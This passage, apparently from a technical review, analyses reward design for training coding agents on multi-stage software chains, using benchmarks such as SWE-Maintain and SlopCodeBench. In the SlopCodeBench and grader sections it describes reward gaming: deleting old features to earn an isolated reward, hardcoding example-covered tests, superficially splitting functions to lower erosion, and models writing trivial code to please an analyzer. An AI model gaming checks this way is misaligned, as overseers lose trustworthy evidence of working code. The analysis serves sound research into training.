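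$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{required}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}+1}{N_{\text{fixed}}+N_{\text{broken}}+1}$$

Here $N_{\text{required}}$ is the number of target tests, $N_{\text{fixed}}$ is the number of those that now pass, and $N_{\text{broken}}$ is the number of regression tests that now fail. The added 1 keeps precision defined when the agent neither fixes nor breaks any tests. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

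In one stage of Dubbo, a Java framework, an agent put a sensible check in the wrong method and broke three regression tests. If a stage has one target test and the agent passes it but breaks three regression tests, recall is 1, precision is $2/5 = 0.4$ and the score is 0.57. A reward that requires every test to pass would be 0. Dubbo's stages average 1.1 target tests and 6,924 regression tests, so breaking even a tiny fraction of the regression tests can outweigh the new feature in the score.

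Deng and colleagues add up recall and precision over a chain. Total recall grows almost linearly, so agents implement about as much of each new request late in the chain as they did early on. Total precision levels off because a regression test that the agent broke earlier usually counts against it at every later stage until it repairs the fault, whereas each stage brings new target tests that give it another chance to gain recall.

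Suppose an agent passes all ten target tests at every stage, but also breaks ten more regression tests each time and never repairs any. Its recall stays at 1, while its precision falls from $11/21 \approx 0.52$ at the first stage to $11/151 \approx 0.07$ at the fourteenth, even though it breaks the same number of new tests at every stage. Rewarding precision at each stage during training would therefore penalize late actions for early mistakes.

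Deng and Chen, in a blog post also titled *EvoClaw*, project that Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45% as the chain continued. Their estimate comes from fitting the curve $y = a(1-e^{-bx})$, where $x$ is progress through the chain and $a$ is the ceiling. This curve always has a ceiling, so the fit can estimate its height but is weak evidence that one exists.

### What an all-or-nothing reward would return

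If a 14-stage chain earned a reward only when the agent resolved every stage, even the best agents in these tests would almost never earn it. If the stages were independent and the agent had a 13.4% chance of resolving each one, it would complete the chain about once in 1.7 trillion attempts. Real stages are neither independent nor equally hard, but the agent would still have to resolve the late stages, which agents rarely did. Almost every group of eight attempts would receive only zero rewards, so spending the $706 would produce no gradient.

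Even a better agent that resolved each stage 80% of the time would succeed on only 4.4% of 14-stage chains. With that agent, 30% of groups would be mixed, and each mixed group would cost about $2,300 at Opus 4.6's price. To succeed on half of its chains, an agent would have to resolve about 95% of stages.

The snapshots allow a reward for each resolved stage instead. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code resolved 11.6% of stages, or about 1.6 per chain, so this reward would often be above zero. Its usefulness would depend on how much it varies across eight rollouts of the same chain, which averages over seven projects do not show.

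### Newer models

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and come close to the maximum score on isolated issues. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September 2026. Progress on chains of changes has been slower. On SlopCodeBench, Snorkel AI measures how often an agent passes a stage and all stages before it. The rate is 9.7% for Opus 4.6, 14.3% for the much newer Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra, the best result on the list.

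*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 50 software chains of 5 to 15 stages. After each stage, the developers' solution replaced the agent's code, so the agent never inherited its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 solved 49.7% of the stages but on average completed only 12.2% of a chain before its first failure. If it had solved each stage independently at the same rate, the average would have been about 11.5%. Ordinary failures were therefore enough to end most of this model's chains early, without any accumulated damage. The other seven models got further than their success rates would predict, so their successes must have been concentrated near the start of the chains. Giving agents at this level clean code at every stage would therefore not be enough to make an all-or-nothing reward practical.

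### Does training on isolated tasks carry over to chains?

GPT 5.2-Codex, a version of GPT 5.2 tuned for coding, scored 13.5% on SWE-Milestone, while GPT 5.2 itself scored 23.3%. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that optimizing a model for isolated coding tasks does not necessarily help it maintain a project over a long period. If skill on isolated tasks transferred fully to chains, there would be little reason to spend compute on chains in training.

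The details only partly fit that reading. GPT 5.2-Codex had lower precision (12.7% against 20.9%), but its recall was lower too (26.7% against 45.8%), so it also implemented much less of the new functionality. It used about a quarter fewer turns and rarely ran tests. Skipping tests does no harm on an isolated task if the agent's first attempt is right, but in a chain any mistake it misses stays in the code. Training on isolated tasks could encourage this habit, but so could a preference for short answers or a poor match between the model and its agent program.

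GPT 5.3-Codex does not show the same weakness. It scored 28.9% in Codex CLI, more than either version of GPT 5.2, though it is also a newer model. In Snorkel AI's results, GPT 5.3-Codex passes 21–26% of stages across three runs when only the tests for the current stage count, and the later general-purpose GPT 5.4 passes 23–26%. Comparing a single pair of models also cannot show which part of the tuning caused the difference, or whether OpenAI tuned the model only on isolated tasks.

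A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on isolated stages and the other on chains, and compare them on chains from projects that neither was trained on. The test would need more than the seven chains in SWE-Milestone, because one unusual project among seven could shift the average by several points.

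## SWE-Maintain: what later results reveal about earlier code

Deng and colleagues found that agents do much worse in chains than on isolated stages. This could be because the agent's earlier code works but is awkward to extend, or because it is broken. Awkward code is the better reason to train on chains, since ordinary tests can catch broken code as soon as the agent submits it. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-stage chains from 50 Python projects, to distinguish these two causes.

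### The same task from two starting points

One of the chains comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first request is for a function that builds a set of patches from a string. The developers wrapped the string in an object that behaves like an open file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The second request is to let the library's main constructor accept strings as well. The same agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused its line-splitting and failed again.

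Pan and colleagues ran the second and third stages of each sequence from two starting points. Let $S_i$ be the code after the developers' first $i$ patches, and $\hat S_i$ the code after the agent's own first $i$ changes. One run of stage $i$ starts from $S_{i-1}$ and the other from $\hat S_{i-1}$, with the same request, agent, limits and hidden tests. Each stage starts a fresh session, so only the code carries over. The difference in success rate measures the effect of building on the agent's own code instead of the developers'. Five agent programs, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

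The comparison needs tests that stay valid as the project changes. Developers sometimes change their minds, so a test from the first stage may rightly fail after the third. Pan and colleagues therefore applied the developers' patches in order and ran all the tests accumulated so far after each one. If $T_i$ stands for the tests of stage $i$ and $\models$ means that the code passes them, a chain had to satisfy

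$$S_i \models \bigcup_{j=1}^{i} T_j \qquad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3$$

The researchers retired tests that a later patch deliberately overrode, which affected six third stages. They also required each stage's target tests to fail before the developers' patch. If a first-stage test fails later in an agent's chain, the fault therefore lies in code the agent wrote. This inference is only as reliable as the tests. For 108 of the 300 stages, the developers' commits had no suitable tests, so the researchers wrote them from the request.

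### Most of the cost comes from tests that already fail

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own earlier code than when they started from the developers' code. All ten combinations of program and model did worse with the agent's own code, and the average loss grew from 4.0 points at the second stage to 7.2 at the third. Each setup was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss, because at the first stage, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

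The gap widens to 14.0 points if success also requires every earlier test to pass. The table uses this stricter definition.

| Later stages | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests and does not already solve the task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

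In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed an earlier test before the new stage began. Only 1.9% of those stages ended with all tests passing, partly because passing them all required the agent to repair a fault that the new request did not mention. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in these cases, as in the python_unidiff example. Where the earlier tests passed, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference was +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1, which allows for a loss of at most half a point.

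Most of these inherited failures began as requests that the agent never fulfilled. Agents solved the first stage only 43% of the time, so about 57% of second stages started with a failure for that reason alone. Agents also broke working code. When they started from the developers' code, they solved about 45.6% of later tasks but only 33.6% without failing an earlier test, so about a quarter of these solutions broke something that had worked before.

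Agents seldom repair inherited failures, mainly because they seldom notice them. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 73 chains in which every stage extends the same feature. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same habit when they gave agents the original request and faulty work that another agent had submitted as complete. On tasks from the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points compared with starting from scratch, although the median inherited solution already passed 98.4% of the tests. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. These agents had a request that described the missing behavior. An agent at a later stage of a chain is working on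 a new request, so it has even less reason to check whether the old one was met.

### What a reward for the whole chain would teach

Pan and colleagues did not train a model, so any implications for training are inferences. A reward for completing all three stages would favor rollouts that fulfill each request and keep the earlier tests passing. It would do little to reward well-structured code, because working code from an agent was as good a starting point as the developers' code.

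An agent can learn both of these lessons from a single-issue task. The trainer can start the third stage from the developers' code and give a reward only if the result passes $T_1 \cup T_2 \cup T_3$. This takes one stage-run instead of three, and the reward comes at the end of the session in which the agent made the mistake. The usual all-tests reward already does this if the regression tests include the tests from earlier changes. On this evidence, a chain would mostly add the habit of not breaking earlier tests, which the agent can learn from regression tests with less compute.

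The weight given to those regression tests can affect training, though. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on single issues, with the share of passing tests as its reward. Most of the tests were regression tests. The average penalty for a patch that made things worse was 3.71 times the average gain for one that made progress. More than half of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, and performance collapsed early in training. An all-or-nothing reward avoids favoring an agent that changes nothing, because that agent fails the target tests and earns zero.

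An agent cannot learn to repair inherited failures from single-issue tasks that start from sound code, because that code has none. A trainer could instead start one-stage episodes from faulty code written by an agent. But if every attempt had the 1.9% success rate that Pan and colleagues observed, only about 14% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure.

Pan and colleagues also found weak evidence of a benefit that only later stages could reward. Among stages with sound starting code, when the agent's earlier change overlapped more with the functions the next task would need, the agent used about 14% fewer tokens and more often succeeded at tasks it had failed when starting from the developers' code. The analysis was exploratory, only four of its 24 estimates differed clearly from zero, and the result for success rests on 53 cases.

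### Are three small stages enough?

These chains may be too small for poor structure to matter. The median developer patch changes 17 lines in one file, and the median project has 1,744 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full. Of the 200 later stages, 55 do not depend on the earlier ones. The comparison on sound code also includes only stages that the agent reached with all earlier tests passing. This favors easy chains, where awkward code is less likely to change the result.

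One chain does show harm from code that passed its tests. In parse_crontab, a library for scheduling rules, the first request was to make the code work under Python 3. The developers defined a missing name, `xrange`, once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests of the first two stages. Code the developers added later relied on the shared definition, so 8 of 10 third-stage tests failed in the agent's version. These failures are partly due to combining the agent's code with the developers', though the same thing could happen in a team.

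Experiments by Patel and colleagues give the objection more support. They compared agent-written and human-written code that both passed the regression tests. Agent-written code lowered success on the next task by an average of 4.05 points for bug fixes, 6.25 for new features and 8.21 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behavior). The largest single drop came on SWE-bench Pro, where the next task changes 5.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The agent had also rewritten the functions that the next task concerned, so its choices had more opportunity to affect the result than in SWE-Maintain. However, they could trace the failing test to changed input checks or error handling in only 20.6% of the cases they examined. Wider regression tests could catch at least some of those changes without a later stage.

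*FeatureArc* provides a test with larger stages, which have a median size of 426 lines of source code. If working code quickly became harder to extend, agents that had passed every earlier stage should succeed less often as the chain went on. Wang and colleagues found no such decline, with success rates between 66.6% and 77.7% at the second, third and later stages. This is evidence against rapid structural damage, but it is not decisive. The study made no comparison with developers' code, and the runs that reach a fourth stage after passing the first three come from stronger agents and easier features, which could hide a decline.

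Their agents also damaged existing behavior less often, in only 3.3% of runs where the complete feature worked at the end. The models were newer than those in SWE-Maintain, and each request precisely described the interface, so either could explain the difference. For such agents, even learning from regression tests may help less, and most of the remaining gain would come from getting each stage right the first time.

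Structure could still affect how much work the agent does. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code on 33 tasks. Cleaner code did not change whether the agent finished, but it reduced the footprint of the agent's work. In SWE-Maintain, even token use barely changed. Where both runs succeeded, the agent used about 3% more tokens on its own code, and the interval included zero. Structure may matter more over longer chains, such as those in SlopCodeBench.

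### Successes cluster on easy chains

The best combination in SWE-Maintain, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, completed 24% of its chains with all tests passing throughout. It solved the first stage 52% of the time. From the developers' code, it passed a later stage and all earlier tests 44.5% of the time. If the stages were independent, it should have completed only about 10% of chains:

$$0.52 \times 0.445 \times 0.445 \approx 0.10$$

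The actual rate is more than twice as high. Of 100 chains, the agent completed the first stage in 52, the first two in 29 and all three in 24. The extra successes come largely from the third stage, which the agent passed 83% of the time after passing the first two.

The likely explanation is that some chains are easy at every stage and others hard. Runs that started from the developers' code support this. Across all agents, these runs succeeded 54.3% of the time at stages where the agent's own earlier work had passed its tests, and 23.7% of the time where it had not. The starting code was sound in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the agents' abilities.

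This clustering makes the 24% a poor guide to training with GRPO, which depends on how much results vary between attempts at the same chain. If every chain had a 24% chance of success on each attempt, 89% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. If the agent always completed 24% of the chains and always failed the rest, the average would be the same but no group would be mixed. Pan and colleagues ran each chain once per combination, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

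Their paired runs allow a rough estimate for single stages. In the 619 pairs with sound starting code, the two runs had different outcomes in only 89, or 14%. Two attempts at a task with success rate $p$ disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so if every task had the average rate of about 56%, they would have disagreed 49% of the time. The total variance of a pass-or-fail result splits into a part within tasks and a part between them:

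$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p), \qquad 0.247 \approx 0.072 + 0.175$$

By this estimate, about 29% of the variance is between attempts at the same task by the same agent, and GRPO can use only this part. The two attempts started from different code, which probably made their results differ more, so the true share may be lower.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents four attempts at each of 26 chains and stopped each attempt at its first failure. At the first stage, 46.7% of these groups of four attempts had at least one success and 31.4% had four, so 15.3% were mixed, with both successes and failures. For the first three stages together, the figures were 26.9% and 7.7%, which leaves 19.2% mixed. Success became rarer, but mixed groups became slightly more common because far fewer groups succeeded every time. The shorter episode still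 needed fewer stage-runs per mixed group, at 26 against as many as 62 for three stages. These averages include several weak agents that hardly ever succeeded, so one well-chosen model could produce mixed groups more often.

When the task is a single issue, successes also cluster on the easier issues. After training with an all-or-nothing reward, the model Xu and colleagues used solved 34.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues per attempt and 56.8% at least once in eight attempts. If all the issues had been equally hard, eight attempts would have solved about 97% of them. During that training, 47.9% of groups of eight attempts produced a gradient.

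Results within a chain are correlated even after accounting for task difficulty. In *FeatureArc*, agents passed the next stage's target tests 70.2% of the time after a passed stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap was still 72.6% against 29.0% when agents were compared on the same stage of the same chain, which removes differences in task difficulty. That gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4 between neighboring stages. Some of it reflects differences between strong and weak agents, which would not exist among rollouts of one model, but inherited faults would remain. With a reward for each stage passed, a ten-stage chain needed more stage-runs than a three-stage chain to detect a better early design once the correlation exceeded about 0.15. If the correlation among rollouts of one model is near 0.4, later stages will mostly repeat the result of the first ones while still using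 their full share of compute.

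## SlopCodeBench: how the definition of success changes the reward signal

SWE-Maintain's chains have three small stages, in projects whose structure developers had already decided. SlopCodeBench, the source of the code-search example, has longer chains and leaves the structure to the agent. Orlanski and colleagues wrote its 36 problems by hand, with 3 to 8 stages per problem and 196 stages in total. Each request describes only how the program should behave through its command line or web interface, and the agent never sees the tests.

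SlopCodeBench uses four kinds of tests. Core tests cover behavior that the request states or shows in an example. Functionality tests check the new behavior exhaustively, and error tests check how the program fails. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier stages. A stage is a strict success if the code passes every test, an isolated success if it passes every test other than the regression tests, and a core success if it passes the core tests. A trainer could use any of these three definitions of success as the reward.

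### What eight attempts could teach

None of the 15 models in the paper completed any of the 36 problems, including GPT 5.5, which had the highest strict score. The table shows the reward signal that a group of eight GPT 5.5 rollouts could provide under each definition of success. Problems have 5.4 stages on average, so eight rollouts produce about 44 stage results.

| What earns a reward | Success rate | Successes in eight attempts at an average problem | Mixed groups if all stages are equally hard | Mixed groups if successes cluster |
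|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage of the problem, strictly | 0% of problems | 0 of 8 | none | none |
| A strict success at one stage | 14.8% of stages | 6 of 44 | 72% | 19% |
| An isolated success at one stage | 28.1% of stages | 12 of 44 | 93% | 30% |
| A core success at one stage | 66.8% of stages | 29 of 44 | 96% | 32% |

For the last three rows, a group is the eight results for the same stage. The last column uses the rough estimate from SWE-Maintain that only 29% of the variance is between attempts at the same task. It also assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This column is probably more accurate than the one before it. In half of the problems, GPT 5.5 had no strict success at any stage, so many groups would contain only failures.

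At $1.51 per stage, one attempt at a problem costs about $8.20 and a group of eight about $66. If the reward required solving the whole problem, the group would produce no gradient. Rewarding each strict success would make some groups useful, and ignoring the regression tests would make considerably more useful. Relaxing the standard further, to the core tests, adds almost nothing on average, because the resulting 67% success rate is not much closer to 50% than the 28% rate without regression tests.

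Rewards for whole chains can still provide a usable signal in some settings, however. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 stages, with four attempts per chain. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of stages but completed the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. These 51 complete attempts covered 22 chains, so it could have completed at most nine chains all four times. Between 13 and 22 of the 69 groups were therefore mixed, with both complete and incomplete attempts. Gemini 4 Argon completed only 10.1% of its attempts, but these covered 19 chains, so at least 16 groups were mixed. A model with about half the success rate may therefore provide as much usable signal.

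These groups would take a long time to run, because agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each stage after the first and the average chain has more than eight stages. The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Opus 5.5 completed 34.7% of its attempts at chains that make existing code faster, but only 8.8% of its attempts at chains more like SlopCodeBench, in which it builds a program and then adapts it to successive versions of a standard.

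### How an early mistake affects later rewards

The first code-search request includes a requirement to skip files that can't be decoded. Suppose an agent misses this requirement, fails one test and then implements the next four requests perfectly. The failed test is repeated as a regression test at every later stage, so strict scoring gives the rollout 0 out of 5, the same as a rollout that never produced a working program, while isolated scoring gives it 4 out of 5.

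The strict score is a reasonable measure of the final program, and it gives the agent a reason to repair the fault, but it is a poor way to compare rollouts. If all eight miss the same case, which is likely when they come from the same model, every later reward is zero unless one of them goes back and fixes it, which agents seldom do. Without that fix, the four further stages use compute but provide no training signal.

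Stopping each rollout at its first strict failure would avoid most of this expense. GPT 5.5 averaged 0.8 strict successes per problem, so a rollout would run for about 1.8 stages instead of 5.4. Cost would fall proportionally more than the number of stages, because the last stage costs 2.2 times as much as the first. If GPT 5.5's costs rose steadily by that factor, its first stage would cost about $0.94 and its last $2.08, and a stopped rollout would cost roughly $2. But training would then rarely include the late stages, which are the reason for using chains.

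Isolated scoring keeps the late stages useful but ignores damage to earlier features. GPT 5.5 had 55 isolated successes but only 29 strict ones. In the other 26, the new feature worked completely and only tests from earlier stages failed. Some of those faults were inherited and some were new, but the scores do not show which. An isolated reward counts all 26 as full successes, so an agent could delete an old feature to make a new one easier to write without losing any reward. This matters most for strong agents. Shen and colleagues found that weaker agents tend to miss early requirements, while the best ones more often fail on corrections and regressions.

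Even isolated success becomes rare towards the end of a problem. Averaged over all models, core success falls from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the ratio of core to isolated success rises from 2.5 to 5.4, so isolated success drops from about 26% to 7%. If all problems were equally hard at a given stage, the share of mixed groups would fall from 91% to 42%. Because late stages also cost more, each mixed group would cost nearly five times as much at the last stage as at the first. Core tests would produce mixed groups 97% of the time at the last stage. That is an advantage, but core tests cover the behavior that is easiest to hardcode, because the agent can read the examples.

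A trainer could combine the two by requiring agents to pass the core tests of the new stage and every earlier one. This would penalize agents for deleting an old feature but not for forgetting an edge case. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard reports how often agents would meet this standard.

Newer models have not raised scores much. On the leaderboard that Snorkel AI maintains, the best isolated score is 32.1%, by GPT 5.6 Sol, and the best core score is 74.0%, by Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Opus 5.5 is also cheaper than GPT 5.5, at about $43 for a group of eight attempts at a problem. Scores may be rising slowly partly because some of the hidden tests check details that the requests leave open. Orlanski and colleagues mention a sorting rule in the third code-search stage that the agent can learn only from an example. In *The Verification Horizon*, badly specified tasks were much more common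 among those the Qwen model never solved, which gives some reason to suspect a similar effect here. In training, a stage that no rollout can pass uses compute but provides no gradient under any of these definitions, except perhaps the core one.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

Tests leave out the structure of the code, so Orlanski and colleagues also measure that directly. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, which counts the independent paths through a function and grows by one with each additional branch. Each function $f$ gets a mass that combines complexity with its number of source lines, $SLOC$:

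$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a search tool has one 117-line matching function with a complexity of 30 and ten 16-line helpers, each with a complexity of 3. The matching function has a mass of about 325 and each helper has a mass of 12, so erosion is $325/445 \approx 0.73$.

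Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It first used a standard library to read command-line options, but ended with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Verbosity grew through this kind of copying. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns barely changed.

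For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 13,667 commits from 473 open-source Python projects. The latest versions of these projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as it did per sampled commit in the human projects, and verbosity nearly seven times as fast. The difference in levels is convincing, because only 18 of the projects were as verbose as the average agent program. The difference in speed is less convincing, because a stage adds a major feature to a small new program, whereas a commit may change a few lines of a large one. Verbosity also rose in 68% of the human projects with at least five sampled commits, so decline is not unique to agents.

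Prompts improved the initial quality of the agents' code. One told agents to avoid habits such as long functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and another told them to plan first. With the first prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Its strict success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, although the size of that drop is uncertain because it comes from single runs. Across the three models tested, the prompts raised the cost per stage by about 12%. Quality still declined from stage to stage about as fast as before, except that GPT 5.4's code improved over the course of a problem under the first prompt.

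### Could code measures serve as rewards?

Erosion and verbosity are attractive as reward signals because a program can compute them from the code alone at every stage, and identical code always gets an identical score. Their values are continuous, so eight rollouts will almost never tie, and a group that fails every test would still produce a gradient.

That gradient may be useless, though. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so eight rollouts with erosion spread evenly between 0.48 and 0.50 get advantages as large as eight spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. A group with no meaningful differences in quality would still produce an update towards whichever rollout happened to have slightly shorter functions.

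The measures would have to predict something useful about later stages to justify this, and they mostly don't. Erosion has a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next stage and 0.167 with the cost of that stage, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the formula, with different cutoffs and different weights for function length, and got much the same result. The number of lines in the program predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502, but that may only be because later stages are harder and have more code. In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues also found no link between any of their six code measures and failure at the next task.

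Erosion is also easy to lower. In the search tool above, an agent could cut the large function into four pieces, each with a complexity below 10, and erosion would drop from 0.73 to zero. The pieces could still call one another in a fixed order and mention every language by name, so adding Go would take just as much work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents that received feedback on complexity as they worked kept their erosion on SlopCodeBench at or below 0.022 at every stage, without any training. A reward based on erosion would therefore soon have no real differences left to reward. The paper also notes that many failures, such as misread requests and missed edge cases, occur in code that is already simple.

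Similar rewards have had discouraging results. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code and found that optimizing a single automated measure invites gaming. Some models trained with reinforcement learning learned to write trivial code, for which an analyzer reports few issues. In Kadam's own experiments, repeated feedback from an analyzer reduced the number of issues it reported, but a language model judge rated the resulting code lower for every model tested.

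The usual protection is to make the quality score depend on correctness. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) scores only code that parses, using Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. This is a weak condition, since an empty function parses. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combines program analysis, aimed mainly at security flaws, with functional tests, which at least give the agent a reason to write code that works.

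If only strict successes on SlopCodeBench could earn a quality score, GPT 5.5 would receive one at just 14.8% of stages, and rewards would be scarce again. If passing the core tests were enough, it would receive one at two-thirds of stages, and the trainer could use the score to rank rollouts that all pass. That is probably the best use for these quality measures, with a small weight and a minimum difference below which the trainer ignores them. It would favor tidier code among equally correct programs, though it is still unproven that tidier code would be easier to extend.

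### Automated graders

A more flexible option is to have another agent read the program, try it out and score it. *The Verification Horizon* describes such a grader for tasks in which an agent writes a whole project from a specification. The grader turns the specification into a checklist, tests each item and gives an overall score. The Qwen researchers compared these scores with the results of the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four solutions each.

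The best grader, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the solution with the highest test score 70.4% of the time. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was 0.579. If it never gave two solutions the same score, it put about 21% of pairs in the wrong order. In training, these errors would push the model towards the worse solution, and it would take more rollouts to average them out.

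The error rate in training could be higher because the researchers deliberately chose solutions with very different test scores, drawn from several models. Eight rollouts from a single model would usually be closer in quality and harder to rank. Grading can also vary between runs. Qwen 3.7 Plus sometimes matched Opus 4.7 at picking the best solution, but its accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points.

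Early versions of the grader made mistakes that a model in training could learn to exploit. They judged code by reading it instead of running it, tested single functions without checking that the whole program started, and sometimes repaired the code before grading it or excused a failing test. Better instructions raised tau from 0.379 to 0.473 with the same underlying model, but an even longer list of rules made most results worse. A grader can also be so strict that it gives every solution a similarly low score. Scores within a group then barely differ and learning stalls, as it does when every rollout fails its tests.

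The Qwen researchers used the grader to select fine-tuning data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 solutions that the grader had approved scored 23.5 points on their benchmark, compared with 21.6 for the same number of solutions chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 solutions, good and bad, gave a score of 24.8, so selection helped when the amount of data was equal, but using all the data helped more.

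Graders that score unfinished work could provide a reward before the chain ends. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) finds that learned graders of this kind can be sensitive to changes in the model they score and in its agent program. Reinforcement learning changes the model with every update, so a learned grader would need regular checks against real outcomes.

All of this evidence concerns how well graders predict test results. For a chain, it would be more valuable if a grader could tell which of two passing first-stage programs will be easier to extend. SlopCodeBench would be a good place to test this. A grader could score the first stage of many rollouts without seeing the later requests, and researchers could then check whether the higher-scoring programs passed more of the later stages or passed them at lower cost.

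## Training on single issues: cost and noise of the shorter alternative

If the later stages of a chain mostly repeat the result of the earlier ones, a trainer may get more from using the same compute on separate short tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes such training in detail. The researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on single GitHub issues. The reward came from the tests, and they used no stronger model as a teacher.

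### From 11% to 39% on single issues

Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 issues from about 3,400 Python projects and kept 7,249. They removed issues with unclear descriptions, issues whose fix changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines, and issues whose tests gave different results across 50 runs.

The untrained model often failed because it wrote its commands in the wrong format. Training therefore began with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model attempts each task several times and then learns to imitate its successful attempts. About 72,000 attempts produced 6,548 successes. The model was not trained to imitate any turn that had caused a formatting error.

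The second step was reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The trainer sampled ten rollouts per issue, compared their rewards and dropped every rollout with an advantage of zero. DAPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it allows larger increases than decreases. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with every turn after the tenth. In the first phase of this training, a successful rollout that used all 40 turns received a reward of zero, the same as a quick failure.

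In the results table, context length is the amount of text the model can process at once, and the newer issues date from two months the training data did not include.

| Point in training | Context length (tokens) | Turn limit | SWE-bench Verified | Solved at least once in ten attempts | Newer issues (May, June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5%, 14.6% |
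| After rejection fine-tuning | 65,000 | – | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5%, 21.0% |
| After the first phase of DAPO | 65,000 | 40 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5%, 31.2% |
| After the second phase of DAPO | 131,000 | 80 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0%, 31.7% |

The second phase allowed episodes twice as long, but its results are weak evidence that longer episodes help. The phase added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and made no clear difference on the newer issues. The final model also had the longer context during evaluation, which could explain part of the gain.

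The training ran on 16 machines with eight H200 processors each. It took more than 100 iterations of 1,000 to 3,000 rollouts each, or at least 100,000 rollouts in total. In the first phase, each iteration produced 3,000 rollouts but made at most eight updates of 128 rollouts each, so only about a third of the rollouts could have contributed to the gradient.

This is probably because successes cluster on easy tasks, as in SWE-Maintain. After fine-tuning, the model solved only 43% of SWE-bench Verified issues at least once in ten attempts, so at most 43% of groups of ten would have contained both successes and failures.

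Before the second phase, Golubev and colleagues removed the issues that the agent had never solved and those it had solved about two-thirds of the time or more, leaving 2,028 issues. Such a filter is practical for single issues because ten attempts at one issue take ten stage-runs, compared with 140 for ten attempts at a 14-stage chain.

The scores are now out of date. In March 2026, *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reported 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a model that the Chinese company Kuaishou offers through its own platform. The best open-weight models have probably reached at least that level since. The method is still a useful baseline for chains, because its episodes are short and its reward depends on one set of tests.

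### Flaky tests

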